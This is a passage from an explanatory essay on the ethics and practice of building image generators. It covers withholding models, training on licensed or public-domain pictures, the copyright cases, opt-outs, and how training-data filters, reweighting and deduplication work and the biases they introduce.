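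The premises also lead to different decisions. Misuse requires access, so a developer can prevent it by keeping the model in-house. If training on people's pictures without their consent wrongs them, it does so as soon as training begins, even if nobody outside the company ever sees the result. A developer who accepts the consent argument therefore has to stop before training or find other data. Google acknowledged the consent problem, but its 2022 decision dealt only with access.

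Few organisations seem to stop for reasons like these. In a public database of AI incidents and controversies, Chappidi and Singh found 91 systems that organisations had abandoned. Ethical concerns contributed in 81 cases, but 77 of the systems were already in use by then, and a database of controversies is likely to collect ethical ones. Practitioners they surveyed described 12 abandoned systems and five more that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Ethical concerns were a factor in only three of these 17 cases, technical difficulties in 14, and shortages of money, staff or computing power in nine. The survey had 28 usable responses, and none of the 17 systems was an image generator, so the proportions mean little. Still, most respondents reported no set procedure for deciding whether to build a system. A developer that wants ethical objections to affect that decision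 probably has to schedule it before spending its budget.

### What withholding costs

Withholding a model denies its benefits to everyone outside the company. The Imagen 3 team lists quick prototypes for businesses and a chance for more people to make visual art as benefits. How much a developer gives up depends on what it wanted the model for. Saharia and colleagues described their main aim as research on generative methods, with products largely out of scope, and Google could pursue that aim without releasing the model. A start-up whose only product is the generator would have nothing to sell if it withheld the model.

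The loss of outside scrutiny is a stronger objection, and Google conceded it from the start. All the public knows about the original Imagen's biases is what Google chose to report from its own small tests. Supervised access for selected researchers restores some of that scrutiny, and Google had outside groups test Imagen 3. But a developer that picks the testers, pays them and receives their reports can still withhold an embarrassing result.

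Another objection is that Google withheld the wrong thing, keeping Imagen's weights but publishing its method. Its paper named the text encoder and gave the sizes of the three image networks and the number of training steps. It also gave the number of chips used, which was 256 for the main network and 128 for each of the two that enlarge its pictures. A well-funded imitator needed little else besides data. In April 2023 a group at Stability AI released DeepFloyd IF, a downloadable generator that closely follows Imagen's design. Withholding the weights had delayed an open equivalent by about eleven months.

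Google could have kept the method secret as well, but then other researchers, including those working on safeguards, would have learned nothing from it. Secrecy would not have delayed others for long, because Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion, which has a different design, only three months after the Imagen paper.

### Would people simply use something else?

The most common objection to restraint is that it is useless because others will release a similar model anyway. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They reject it because friction, meaning anything that makes abuse slower or more difficult, reduces the total amount of abuse even when other tools exist. They conclude that developers should release models more safely and do not want to prohibit powerful open ones, but the same reasoning applies to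 withholding a model.

The disagreement comes down to how readily people switch. Let H be the harm that people would do with the new model if they had it, and s the share of that harm they would do with other tools if they didn't. Withholding the model then prevents

(1 − s) · H

Suppose people would have made 1,000 fake intimate pictures with the new model, and would make 800 of them by other means if it were withheld. Then s, the share made anyway, is 0.8, and withholding the model prevents 200 pictures. Calling restraint useless assumes that s is very close to 1, whereas the argument that friction prevents some harm requires only that s be noticeably below 1.

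The same applies to the benefits. If B is the benefit of the new model and b the share that people would get from other generators, withholding costs (1 − b) · B. Supposing that harm and benefit can be measured on one scale, which supporters of not building would dispute, withholding is the better choice when

(1 − s) · H > (1 − b) · B

If abusers and ordinary users switch equally readily, s equals b, the two brackets cancel, and the developer compares H with B as if no other generator existed. The availability of other tools then makes the decision matter less, but it doesn't favour release. Anyone who assumes equal switching also can't consistently argue that abusers will find another generator while ordinary users won't.

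The existence of other tools strengthens the case for release only if abusers would switch to them more readily than ordinary users would. If 90% of abusers and 50% of ordinary users would switch, the harm has to be more than five times the benefit for withholding to make sense. If those shares are reversed, the benefit has to be more than five times the harm for release to make sense. Ordinary users can probably find a substitute more easily, since any reputable hosted service will do, while an abuser needs one with weak safeguards. But an abuser needs only one and may be willing to search for it.

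Kamachee and colleagues offer mixed evidence about switching, and their main comparison is with digital piracy. In research they cite, removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, although determined people could still find the pirated copies. This shows that small obstacles change some people's behaviour. But most people reach most pirated copies through search engines, whereas a developer that withholds one generator removes only one source. The comparison therefore supports action by distribution platforms more than restraint by one company.

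Their count of sexual pictures on a large distribution platform is less encouraging. Searches for such pictures made with Stable Diffusion 2, whose training data Stability AI had filtered, returned 128 results, against at least 300,000 for its successor SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering works. It does suggest that people rarely used the filtered model for sexual content, but also that those who wanted such content went elsewhere. When another platform rule banned models of real people in May 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to a different site. Evidently, s is high for committed users like these.

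Casual users may behave differently. In late December 2025, people began using the image-editing function of Grok, a hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to sexualise photographs of others. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of as many as 7,751 sexualised images in an hour at the peak. Downloadable generators capable of this had existed for three years, and some of Grok's users had no doubt tried them, but a surge on that scale is hard to explain unless many people had not bothered until a hosted tool made it easy. Many perpetrators are also minors with little technical skill, as Kamachee and colleagues point out, and they are the most likely to give up when a tool is hard to use.

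The value of s therefore depends on who the likely abusers are and what the new model would offer them. Keeping back a model that would let a bored fifteen-year-old make realistic fakes of real people could prevent a lot of abuse, even if worse tools are freely available. The value also rises as alternatives spread, so keeping a model back achieves most when its capability is new, which is about when Google held back Imagen.

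Kamachee and colleagues add that early decisions by large companies shape what users expect and what other developers do. If so, one company's restraint could also reduce harm from other developers' models, which the formula leaves out. Imagen is a discouraging example, since Google's caution did not stop Stability AI from releasing the weights of its own model the same summer.

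## Training on licensed or public-domain pictures instead

A developer that accepts the consent argument against scraping has to find other pictures before training. Enough licensed and public-domain pictures exist to build a useful generator, though a licence often resolves less of the consent problem than developers suggest.

### Sources and prices

Stock libraries, which sell pictures to publishers and advertisers, are the largest source. Their contributors accept terms that may also allow AI training. People attach standard Creative Commons (CC) licences to their own work so that others can reuse it for free, sometimes on conditions such as no commercial use. Public-domain pictures have no copyright, because it has expired or the maker gave it up. In *Public Domain 12M*, Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) gathered 12.4 million pictures that were in the public domain or free of restrictions.

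A developer can also commission pictures, which gives it the most control but takes the longest. In 2025, Sony AI published a commissioned collection for testing image software for bias. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, who were paid and may withdraw their consent. A training set of 70 million pictures would be almost 7,000 times as large.

Licensing existing pictures is far cheaper. Reuters reported in April 2024 that Freepik, a Spanish stock library, had licensed most of its 200 million pictures to two technology companies for two to four cents each. At that price, 70 million pictures would cost $1.4 million to $2.8 million, and the 860 million that Google used for Imagen would have cost $17 million to $34 million.

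Google could easily afford to license its training pictures, but for a small developer the licences can cost far more than the computing. *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024) describes a generator trained on 37 million pictures, none of them bought, with $1,890 worth of computing. At Freepik's prices, licensing those pictures would have cost at least $740,000.

Little of this money reaches any one photographer. If a library kept two thirds of a three-cent fee per picture, someone with 1,000 pictures in the sale would get $10. Shutterstock pays its contributors from a fund and lets them keep their pictures out of future data sales. Adobe pays bonuses to the contributors whose pictures it trains on, but gave them no way to opt out when it launched its generator. Those who objected could take their pictures down, but that doesn't change a model already trained on them.

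### Writing the missing captions

Stock pictures usually come with keywords, but an amateur's holiday photograph may have only a file name. In that case, the developer uses a captioning model, an AI system that describes pictures in words. In one example from *Stretching Each Dollar*, a picture had the web caption "Blood Donor Cats", and the captioning model wrote that a cat with a white nose and white whiskers is looking up. The new caption is much better for teaching a generator what cats look like, but it omits that the cat is a blood donor.

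Names can disappear from captions in the same way, because a captioning model may describe a senator only as a man at a lectern. A generator trained on such captions will be worse at drawing real people by name. That frustrates some legitimate users but also removes one easy way to make fakes.

However, captioning can bring scraped data back in. BLIP-2, a widely used captioning model, was trained on 129 million pictures, including 115 million from LAION-400M. A ready-made text encoder may also have been trained on scraped data. A developer that wants to avoid scraped data entirely therefore has to check every borrowed part as well as its own pictures.

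### CommonCanvas

In 2023 Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues set out to learn whether Creative Commons pictures alone could support a good generator. Their paper on the result, CommonCanvas, also forms a chapter of the doctoral thesis *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). They worked in four steps:

1. They measured how much data they needed, by training models like Stable Diffusion 2 on smaller and smaller samples of LAION's English pairs. About 70 million pairs, 3% of the total, gave the same quality as the full set.
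2. They collected about 70 million photographs from a public archive of Flickr pictures with Creative Commons licences, leaving out those whose licences forbid adapted versions. Only about a third allowed commercial use.
3. They had BLIP-2 write the captions.
4. They trained several generators, using engineering shortcuts that made training 2.71 times as fast. One was to compress every picture once in advance instead of each time the model saw it.

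The cost of computing was not a serious obstacle. MosaicML, where several of the researchers worked, had already rebuilt Stable Diffusion 2 for less than $50,000 with similar methods.

Human raters judged the largest CommonCanvas model to be about as good as Stable Diffusion 2. This is encouraging, but it slightly overstates the quality of the training data, because that model had a larger image network than Stable Diffusion 2. Stable Diffusion 2 was also almost a year old by then and no longer the best downloadable generator. CommonCanvas was worse at drawing celebrities, as one would expect from its captions, although it could draw some of them.

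A model trained on licensed pictures can still draw famous characters. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) shows pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader that CommonCanvas generated, and pictures of the same characters from its training data. A photographer can license a snapshot of somebody in a Darth Vader costume, but has no right to license the character. Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that developers should control what a model produces, because leaving a work out of the training data does not guarantee that the model can't imitate it. Developers who train on licensed pictures therefore still need to check their model's output.

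### Adobe Firefly

Adobe launched its Firefly generator in March 2023 and called it "commercially safe". It said it had trained Firefly mainly on Adobe Stock, its library of hundreds of millions of licensed pictures, and it offers some business customers protection against copyright claims. Adobe has published much less about Firefly than the CommonCanvas team did about its models, and it has not disclosed the training cost or the exact number of pictures. Firefly is good evidence that a large company can sell a generator trained mainly on licensed pictures, but the missing details make it hard to judge how licensed data affects quality.

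In April 2024, Bloomberg's *Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training* reported that Adobe had also trained Firefly on pictures from rival generators, which its publicity had never made clear. These made up about 5% of the training data, according to The Decoder, and some came from Midjourney, a commercial generator whose developer trained it on scraped pictures. Adobe Stock accepted AI-generated pictures from contributors, and Adobe trained Firefly on that library. Shibu's *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* notes that Adobe paid the bonus to those contributors as well.

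Five per cent of Firefly's training pictures were AI-generated. Through those made with Midjourney, Firefly could learn from artists who had never licensed anything to Adobe, because Midjourney had already learned from their work. Adobe replied that its moderators screen all submissions, including for references to artists' names. A critic quoted by Creative Bloq objected that many of the generated pictures had artists' names in their metadata, the descriptive information stored with a picture. Adobe could have left out every picture labelled as AI-generated, although that only works if contributors label them honestly.

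Since April 2025, Adobe has also offered generators from Google, OpenAI and other companies inside the Firefly app. Adobe's promise about training data doesn't cover them. Its decision to add them suggests that many customers care more about the results than about where the training pictures came from.

### Newer licensed models

Freepik and the AI company Fal released F Lite in April 2025. Anyone may download its 10 billion weights. Its developers trained it on about 80 million licensed pictures that they considered free of sexual content. Training took 64 of Nvidia's H100 processors about two months, or roughly 93,000 processor-hours, which would cost between $190,000 and $280,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per processor-hour. Freepik did not claim that F Lite matched the leading generators.

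FIBO, from the Israeli company Bria, is a stronger example. Bria trained the 8-billion-parameter model on licensed pictures with extremely detailed captions (Gutflaish, Kachlon and colleagues, *Generating an Image From 1,000 Words*, 2025). Each caption follows a fixed structure, with separate entries for features such as lighting, camera angle and the position of objects. When a user types a short request, a language model first expands it into the same format. FIBO followed requests more closely than any other open-weight generator in Bria's tests.

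The company ran those tests on its own product, and following a request closely is only one part of quality. But FIBO's results suggest that developers can close much of the gap between licensed and scraped data with better captions, which they can generate, instead of more pictures, which they have to buy. Scraped data is still more varied. Stock libraries have plenty of pictures of office workers but few of things nobody pays for, and a generator needs to train on many different combinations to draw new ones.

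Bria also pays for training pictures with a share of revenue rather than a flat fee, using software to estimate which pictures contributed to each output. This is more appealing, but nobody can reliably trace a generated picture back to particular training pictures, so the shares probably depend more on how closely a training picture resembles the output than on how much it influenced it.

### Whether the people in the pictures agreed

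The photographer normally owns the copyright in a photograph and can license it, but that license doesn't show that the person pictured consented to its use.

| Source | Permission from the maker | Permission from the person shown |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned pictures | A contract that can name AI training | A consent form that can name AI training |
| Stock pictures for advertising | The library's general terms | A signed release for commercial use, often older than image generators |
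| Stock pictures for news | The library's general terms | Usually none |
| Creative Commons | A licence for reuse, seldom granted with AI in mind | Usually none |
| Public domain | None needed | Usually none, though many of the people are long dead |

In 2019 NBC News reported that IBM had taken about a million photographs from the archive behind CommonCanvas to help develop face recognition. IBM had chosen pictures with Creative Commons licences, but several photographers said that the people in them did not know about this use. Creative Commons responded that copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy. Training a generator on the same archive raises the same privacy problem, even if every licence is in order.

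Stock pictures for advertising are better, because libraries require a release from anyone recognisable, or from a parent if the person is a child. But someone who agreed in 2015 to appear in advertisements did not knowingly agree to help train a model that could replace future photo shoots. The release may well be legally sufficient, but people can disagree about whether it amounts to consent to a use that nobody had yet imagined. A developer that wants to be sure of consent would have to ask again.

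### Harms that licensing reduces, and harms it leaves

Licensing helps artists and photographers most, since they at least get a contract and some money. If the pictures come from a stock library, it also keeps out most private photographs, such as the family pictures of children that Human Rights Watch found in LAION-5B. Flickr is less safe, because people upload family albums there and may attach a free licence without much thought.

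Illegal material should be much rarer too. Stock libraries identify their contributors and have moderators review submissions, so they probably contain little abuse material. Scanning is still worthwhile because fingerprint checks cost little compared with the licences. An open archive offers less protection because almost anyone can contribute to it.

Training on licensed or public-domain pictures does not prevent deception, because a convincing fake picture of a bombed street misleads people whatever the generator was trained on. In November 2023 the Australian news site Crikey found that Adobe Stock was selling AI-generated pictures of the war in Gaza, and that some small websites had published them without saying they were fake.

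Licensing also does little to prevent sexual images of real people, such as fake nudes that pupils make of a classmate, unless the developer chooses its training pictures to prevent them. Getty Images, one of the largest picture agencies, trained its own generator on advertising pictures and left out its news archive, so the training data included far fewer politicians and film stars. F Lite's developers left out sexual content. These choices help, but a developer could also make them with scraped pictures. F Lite and CommonCanvas also have open weights, so a user can add a face or nudity by fine-tuning.

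### The copyright cases in late 2026

Developers may also consider licensing because nobody knows whether scraping was legal. In the United States, the answer depends on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider factors such as whether the copier made something new and whether the copying damages the market for the original. No American court has yet ruled on fair use in the training of an image generator.

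The nearest thing to a precedent is a ruling on a legal research tool. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a search tool on Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads it as denying fair use wherever people already sell such data for training or are starting to. If that is right, companies like Adobe and Freepik weaken the fair use defence for everyone else, because each licence they buy or sell helps prove that a market exists.

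That reading may be too broad. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing product, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that Ross's tool did not generate anything and competed more directly with its source than most generators do. Lower courts have also ruled more favorably for developers of language models. Contreras (2026) lists a ruling that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, although its library of pirated copies was not, and another in Meta's favor, mainly because the authors who sued had argued their case badly.

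Andersen v. Stability AI, filed in January 2023, is one of several lawsuits over image generators. In it, artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway and DeviantArt. In August 2024 the judge let them pursue the theory that the model contains their works in some form, so that distributing the model means distributing the works. The artists still have to show that the model does contain them, as the law journal NYU JIPEL explains. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that tracks these lawsuits, gives 17 February 2027 as the date of the hearing that could decide the case without a trial.

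Getty Images is suing Stability AI in England and the United States. It largely lost in the English High Court on 4 November 2025. Getty had dropped its claims about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains. It still claimed that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country, but the judge rejected this because the weights do not store Getty's pictures. Getty took that point to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The trial in its American case is set for January 2028.

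The British appeal matters most to developers that publish weights. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that people in Britain download a copy of an open model, whereas a hosted model stays on servers abroad. If Getty wins, publishing the weights could infringe copyright in Britain, but offering the same model through a website presumably would not. The theory in Andersen also implies that publishing weights carries more legal risk than hosting a model. Developers that want to release open weights so have more to gain from licensed data than those that keep their models on their own servers.

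Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed with a suit that the court has joined to theirs. The studios object as much to Midjourney's output as to its training, since users can generate the studios' characters. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 a judge approved a procedure under which Midjourney must hand over every picture and video it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its generator, with captions. Midjourney must also have a named person swear that nothing is missing. A developer that trains on scraped data may one day have to let its opponents search the whole collection.

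Midjourney has asked the court to dismiss the claim that it is responsible for its users' infringements, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited such liability for internet providers. The studios reply, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, that the ruling doesn't protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement. Licensed data would not fully protect a developer from such claims, because a model trained on it, such as CommonCanvas, can still draw Darth Vader.

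AI companies still face new lawsuits over training data. In July 2026 the car photography company Evox sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt over at least 100,000 pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. Licensing that many pictures at Freepik's prices would have cost $2,000 to $4,000. Evox would surely have asked for more, but a licence would probably still have cost less than the lawsuit will.

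### Opt-outs

A developer that finds licensing too expensive can scrape pictures but leave out those whose owners object. The EU's 2019 copyright directive encourages this by letting companies copy works that are lawfully accessible online in order to analyse them, unless the owner has reserved the right in an appropriate way, such as with a machine-readable notice. Commonly, a website uses a robots.txt file to ask scraping programs to stay away, or an owner enters individual pictures in a register that developers agree to consult.

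The best-known register belongs to Spawning, the start-up behind *Public Domain 12M*. Stability AI promised to respect it when training Stable Diffusion 3. By March 2023 the register held about 80 million pictures, equal to roughly 3% of LAION-5B's English pairs. Most of them came from agreements with platforms such as Shutterstock and ArtStation, while individuals using the search tool had entered only about 40,000.

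One reason is that people don't know their options. For *Somesite I Used to Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 200 professional artists and found that about 60% had never heard of robots.txt. They also checked more than 1,100 artists' websites and found that over three quarters were on hosting services that did not let the artist edit the file. Most of the scraping programs run by large AI companies obeyed the file when it was there, but ByteDance's did not. ByteDance is TikTok's parent company.

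In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let owners specify how OpenAI may use their work. The company said the tool would be in place by 2025 but missed that deadline. Owners who object to the use of their work can also lose in court. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures from a stock website whose terms forbade automated copying. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled for LAION, partly because software in 2021 could not be expected to interpret a ban written in ordinary language.

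Even when developers fully honour opt-outs, they protect only some of the people concerned. A robots.txt file covers one website, so copies of the same picture on other sites remain available. An opt-out register helps only with models trained after the entry is made. Both methods are for people who own pictures or run websites. They leave out a child in somebody else's holiday photograph, who doesn't run the website and will probably never learn that the picture is online.

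## Filtering scraped data: the procedure and its side effects

A developer that scrapes pictures, with or without opt-outs, still has to decide which ones to train on. Data filtering means removing chosen kinds of pictures before training. A program does this, and it makes mistakes. Its detection rate is the share of unwanted pictures it finds, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless pictures it removes.

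In a 2022 blog post, OpenAI gave one of the most detailed public accounts of the procedure, describing how it had prepared DALL·E 2's training data of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures, corrected a bias that this filtering had caused, and removed near-duplicates so that the model would not copy them.

### Building the filter

OpenAI's filters were classifiers, networks that score how likely a picture is to belong to a category. It built them in four steps:

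1. Define the category, such as graphic violence.
2. Collect a few hundred examples of pictures that belong to it and pictures that don't, and train a first classifier on them.
3. Improve the classifier by active learning, in which a program picks out the pictures most worth labelling and people label only those.
4. Run the classifier on the whole collection and remove every picture that scores above a threshold.

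The definition of unsafe content strongly affects which images a filter removes. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a paper on how training data leads to unsafe output, reports that four ready-made safety classifiers, run on the same 1.5 million web photographs, flagged 0.9%, 1.1%, 1.2% and 3.4% of the pictures. Together they flagged 6.1%. The separate figures add up to only 6.6%, so more than nine in ten of the flagged pictures were flagged by just one classifier.

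OpenAI used active learning in two ways. The first, meant to reduce false positives, was to set the classifier to flag nearly every unwanted image, along with many harmless ones, and have people label the flagged images. Most were harmless, so the classifier learned what not to flag, and the labellers saw fewer disturbing images.

Because this could not show what the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it, each on a different part of the labelled pictures, and tested each version on the rest. The tests revealed which unwanted pictures the classifier tended to classify as harmless. A program then searched the unlabelled collection for similar-looking pictures, and people labelled those too. The search starts from unwanted pictures that people have already labelled, so it is unlikely to find a kind that resembles none of them.

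For the final run, OpenAI chose a strict threshold and accepted that it would lose many harmless pictures. It reasoned that teaching a model something new later by fine-tuning is much easier than making it forget something it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's content rules.

This can happen even with a good filter. Suppose that 1% of 400 million pictures are unwanted, and that the filter detects 99% of those but also wrongly flags 4% of the harmless pictures. It removes 3.96 million unwanted pictures and 15.84 million harmless ones, about 5% of the collection in total. Four fifths of the removed pictures are harmless, and 40,000 unwanted ones remain. OpenAI did not publish its filters' detection rate, so outsiders can't work out how many unwanted pictures remained in its data.

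To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of its earlier generator GLIDE, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and less violent output when asked for such content. OpenAI gave no figures, and the comparison doesn't show whether filtering stops determined misuse, which Creţu and colleagues later tested.

### The bias that the filter caused

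The comparison also revealed a side effect OpenAI had not expected. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy generated more men than women, but the filtered copy generated almost only men.

OpenAI suspected two causes. The collection may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfect filter for sexual content would remove more pictures of women. The classifier may also have flagged harmless pictures of women. To measure the effect, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters had used only the pictures, so the captions provided a separate check. The word "woman" had become 14% less frequent, and "man" 6% less frequent.

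If the captions had mentioned women and men equally often before filtering, they would mention about 91 women for every 100 men afterward. That change seems too small to make chief executives almost all male. Either the filter removed images of women much more often from some kinds of picture than from others, or the generator exaggerated the imbalance in its data.

OpenAI corrected the bias by reweighting, which means making some of the remaining pictures count for more in training. In its example, a filter removes 75% of the dog pictures and 50% of the cat pictures from a collection with equal numbers of each. If the collection started with 100 of each, 25 dogs and 50 cats would remain, and a model trained on them would draw cats about twice as often as dogs. Multiplying the training error for every dog picture by two restores the balance, because it has the same effect as showing the model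 each dog picture twice.

With real data, nobody can list every kind of picture that a filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier, which looked at pictures drawn equally from the unfiltered and filtered collections and estimated which collection each had come from. Each picture x in the filtered collection then received the weight

weight(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

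Here P(unfiltered | x) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that x came from the unfiltered collection, and P(filtered | x) is 1 minus that estimate. If P(unfiltered | x) is 0.8, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Pictures like x make up four times as large a share of the unfiltered collection as of the filtered one.

The formula gives the right answer for the cats and dogs. Dogs make up half of the unfiltered collection and a third of the filtered one, so each dog gets a weight of (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5. Cats make up half of the unfiltered collection and two thirds of the filtered one, so each cat gets a weight of (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat.

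OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak. A very powerful one could work out the filter's exact rule and would then give every surviving picture the same weight, because filtering increases each one's share of the collection by the same factor. That would defeat the purpose. A weak classifier recognises only broad kinds of picture, such as dogs, whose shares need correcting.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within 1% of their original values, one slightly lower and the other slightly higher. OpenAI swaps the order of the words when it repeats the earlier figures, so it isn't clear which ended up higher. Either way, the gap between the two changes shrank from eight percentage points to two.

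Reweighting only undoes the bias that the filter added. A model trained on reweighted data would still draw mostly male chief executives, as the unfiltered copy of GLIDE did. Reweighting also can't bring back a kind of picture that the filter removed completely, because no examples of it are left to weight more heavily.

For its next generator, OpenAI loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual and hateful images, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave OpenAI more training data and made the model less biased against drawing women. However, DALL·E 3 by default drew a disproportionate number of people who looked white, female and young. An early version could still produce sexual content, and OpenAI relied partly on checking requests and finished images to stop it. A developer that publishes its model's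 weights can't rely on such checks, so it has more reason to keep a strict filter threshold and accept the side effects.

### Memorisation and near-duplicates

Some of DALL·E 2's internal predecessors occasionally reproduced training pictures almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation. This can infringe copyright or expose private photographs. To measure how often it happened, OpenAI had a model generate pictures for 50,000 captions from its training data. A program ranked the results by how closely they resembled the original pictures, and people checked the closest matches. They found a few hundred copies, equal to less than 1% of the number of captions.

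Almost all of the copied pictures were simple graphics, and every one had many near-duplicates in the training data. For instance, the data might contain drawings of the same clock at one, two and three o'clock.

*From Modes to Memories* (2026) tested the effect of duplicates by training a small diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny pictures, with 64 of the pictures repeated between 2 and 800 times. The repeats made up about a fifth of the training data, but 16,605 of the 50,000 pictures the model generated, or about a third, were copies of a repeated picture. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports that a model can memorise its duplicated pictures while still producing new ones based on the rest. A developer who sees many original pictures from a model may therefore not notice that it also copies a few training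 pictures.

OpenAI decided to keep only one picture from each group of near-duplicates. Checking every pair of pictures would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so it had a program sort the pictures into clusters of similar ones and compare only pictures in the same cluster. With 1,024 clusters of equal size, this takes about a thousandth as many comparisons. In a test on part of the data, this method found 85% of the duplicate pairs and missed those whose two pictures were in different clusters.

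The boundaries change if the program forms the clusters from a different random sample of the data, so OpenAI clustered the data in five different ways and compared each picture with everything in its five clusters. This found 97% of the pairs. If each clustering had missed a random 15% of pairs, all five together would have missed fewer than one in 10,000. Some pairs are therefore probably hard to bring together wherever the boundaries fall.

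Removing duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter. OpenAI worried that this would make the model worse, because near-duplicates can contain useful differences. For example, a model might learn to tell the time from many similar pictures of clocks. But when OpenAI trained one model on the full data and another on the reduced data, human raters slightly preferred the second model's pictures.

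OpenAI then repeated the test with 50,000 captions and found no copies, even after comparing each generated picture with the entire training set. The true rate for such captions is therefore probably below 3 in 50,000. At 3 in 50,000, a service that generates a million pictures a day would still produce 60 copies a day. The rate for ordinary requests is probably lower, since a model is most likely to copy a picture when given that picture's caption.

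Removing duplicates has also helped in later models. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes exact copying as much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data. Its experiments on Stable Diffusion 2 concentrate on template memorisation, in which the model repeats the layout of a training picture but varies some details. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that copying is harder to detect and prevent when it affects only part of a picture. A search for near-identical whole pictures, like OpenAI's, could miss this partial copying.

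Removing duplicates also does little about features that many different pictures share. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) finds that models tend to reproduce the most common parts of their training pictures, even when training stops before they have memorised whole pictures. This may partly explain why generated pictures often look alike.

### What other filters remove by mistake

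Other nudity filters also flag women more often than men, as OpenAI's did. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three widely used filters on pictures of people that they took to be harmless. NSFW, or "not safe for work", means sexual, violent or otherwise offensive. The worst result came from a classifier that LAION supplied with LAION-5B, which flagged 18.5% of the women and 0.7% of the men in one set of web pictures. On the same set, one of the other filters flagged 1.2% of the women and 0.2% of the men, and the other flagged 5.5% and 4.1%.

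Many of the flagged women were playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Leu and colleagues found that the LAION classifier was triggered mainly by faces, especially women's. Another filter flagged sausages and doughnuts. Some of the web pictures may have been mildly suggestive, which would make the filters seem less accurate than they are. But the LAION classifier also flagged 5.1% of women and 0.8% of men in MS-COCO, the hand-captioned collection.

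Nudity filters wrongly flag art even more often. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on contemporary artworks that had faced censorship and on pictures from WikiArt, an online art collection. Depending on the classifier, between 21.5% and 47.9% of the contemporary works were wrongly flagged, as were between 7.4% and 35.8% of the WikiArt pictures. A developer that uses such a filter will lose many paintings of nudes that museums show to schoolchildren, and its model will probably be worse at drawing the human body.

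Filters unrelated to safety can also distort a collection. LAION used CLIP filtering to discard pictures whose captions didn't match. Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied this kind of filtering to 12.8 million image-caption pairs and kept the 30% with the best scores. Among pictures showing a single face, there were 42% more men than women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. The disparity was clearest between the ages of 40 and 69, where the filter kept 20 to 24% of women's pictures, depending on the age group, and 28% of men's. It also kept 48% of pairs with English captions but no more than 35% for any other common language, and it was especially likely to drop pairs whose captions contained words for gay, lesbian or transgender people.

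Hong and colleagues used software to guess people's age and gender, and they can't rule out that some groups appear more often on websites with poor captions. Either way, CLIP filtering left the collection less balanced. It also let some sexual material through. The researchers found 211 sexually explicit captions from adult and other explicit websites. These captions had already passed a filter for sexual text, and CLIP filtering kept 11 of them.

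Many developers also remove pictures that a program gives low scores for visual appeal. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, studied the scoring program that LAION made for this purpose, which Stability AI used for the first versions of Stable Diffusion. The program was more likely to give a picture a high score if the caption mentioned women, and less likely if it mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. When they ran it on about 249,000 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, none of the African, Islamic, or Greek and Roman art reached 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality. This is partly because the program scores paintings and photographs higher than objects, but Taylor and colleagues also trace its scoring to the people whose ratings it was trained on, mainly English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

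A nudity filter therefore tends to remove pictures of women, while an aesthetic filter tends to keep them. A developer that uses both can't assume the biases cancel out, because the pictures of women that the aesthetic filter keeps may be of a particular kind. The developer has to measure the finished collection, and OpenAI's word count is an easy way to start.

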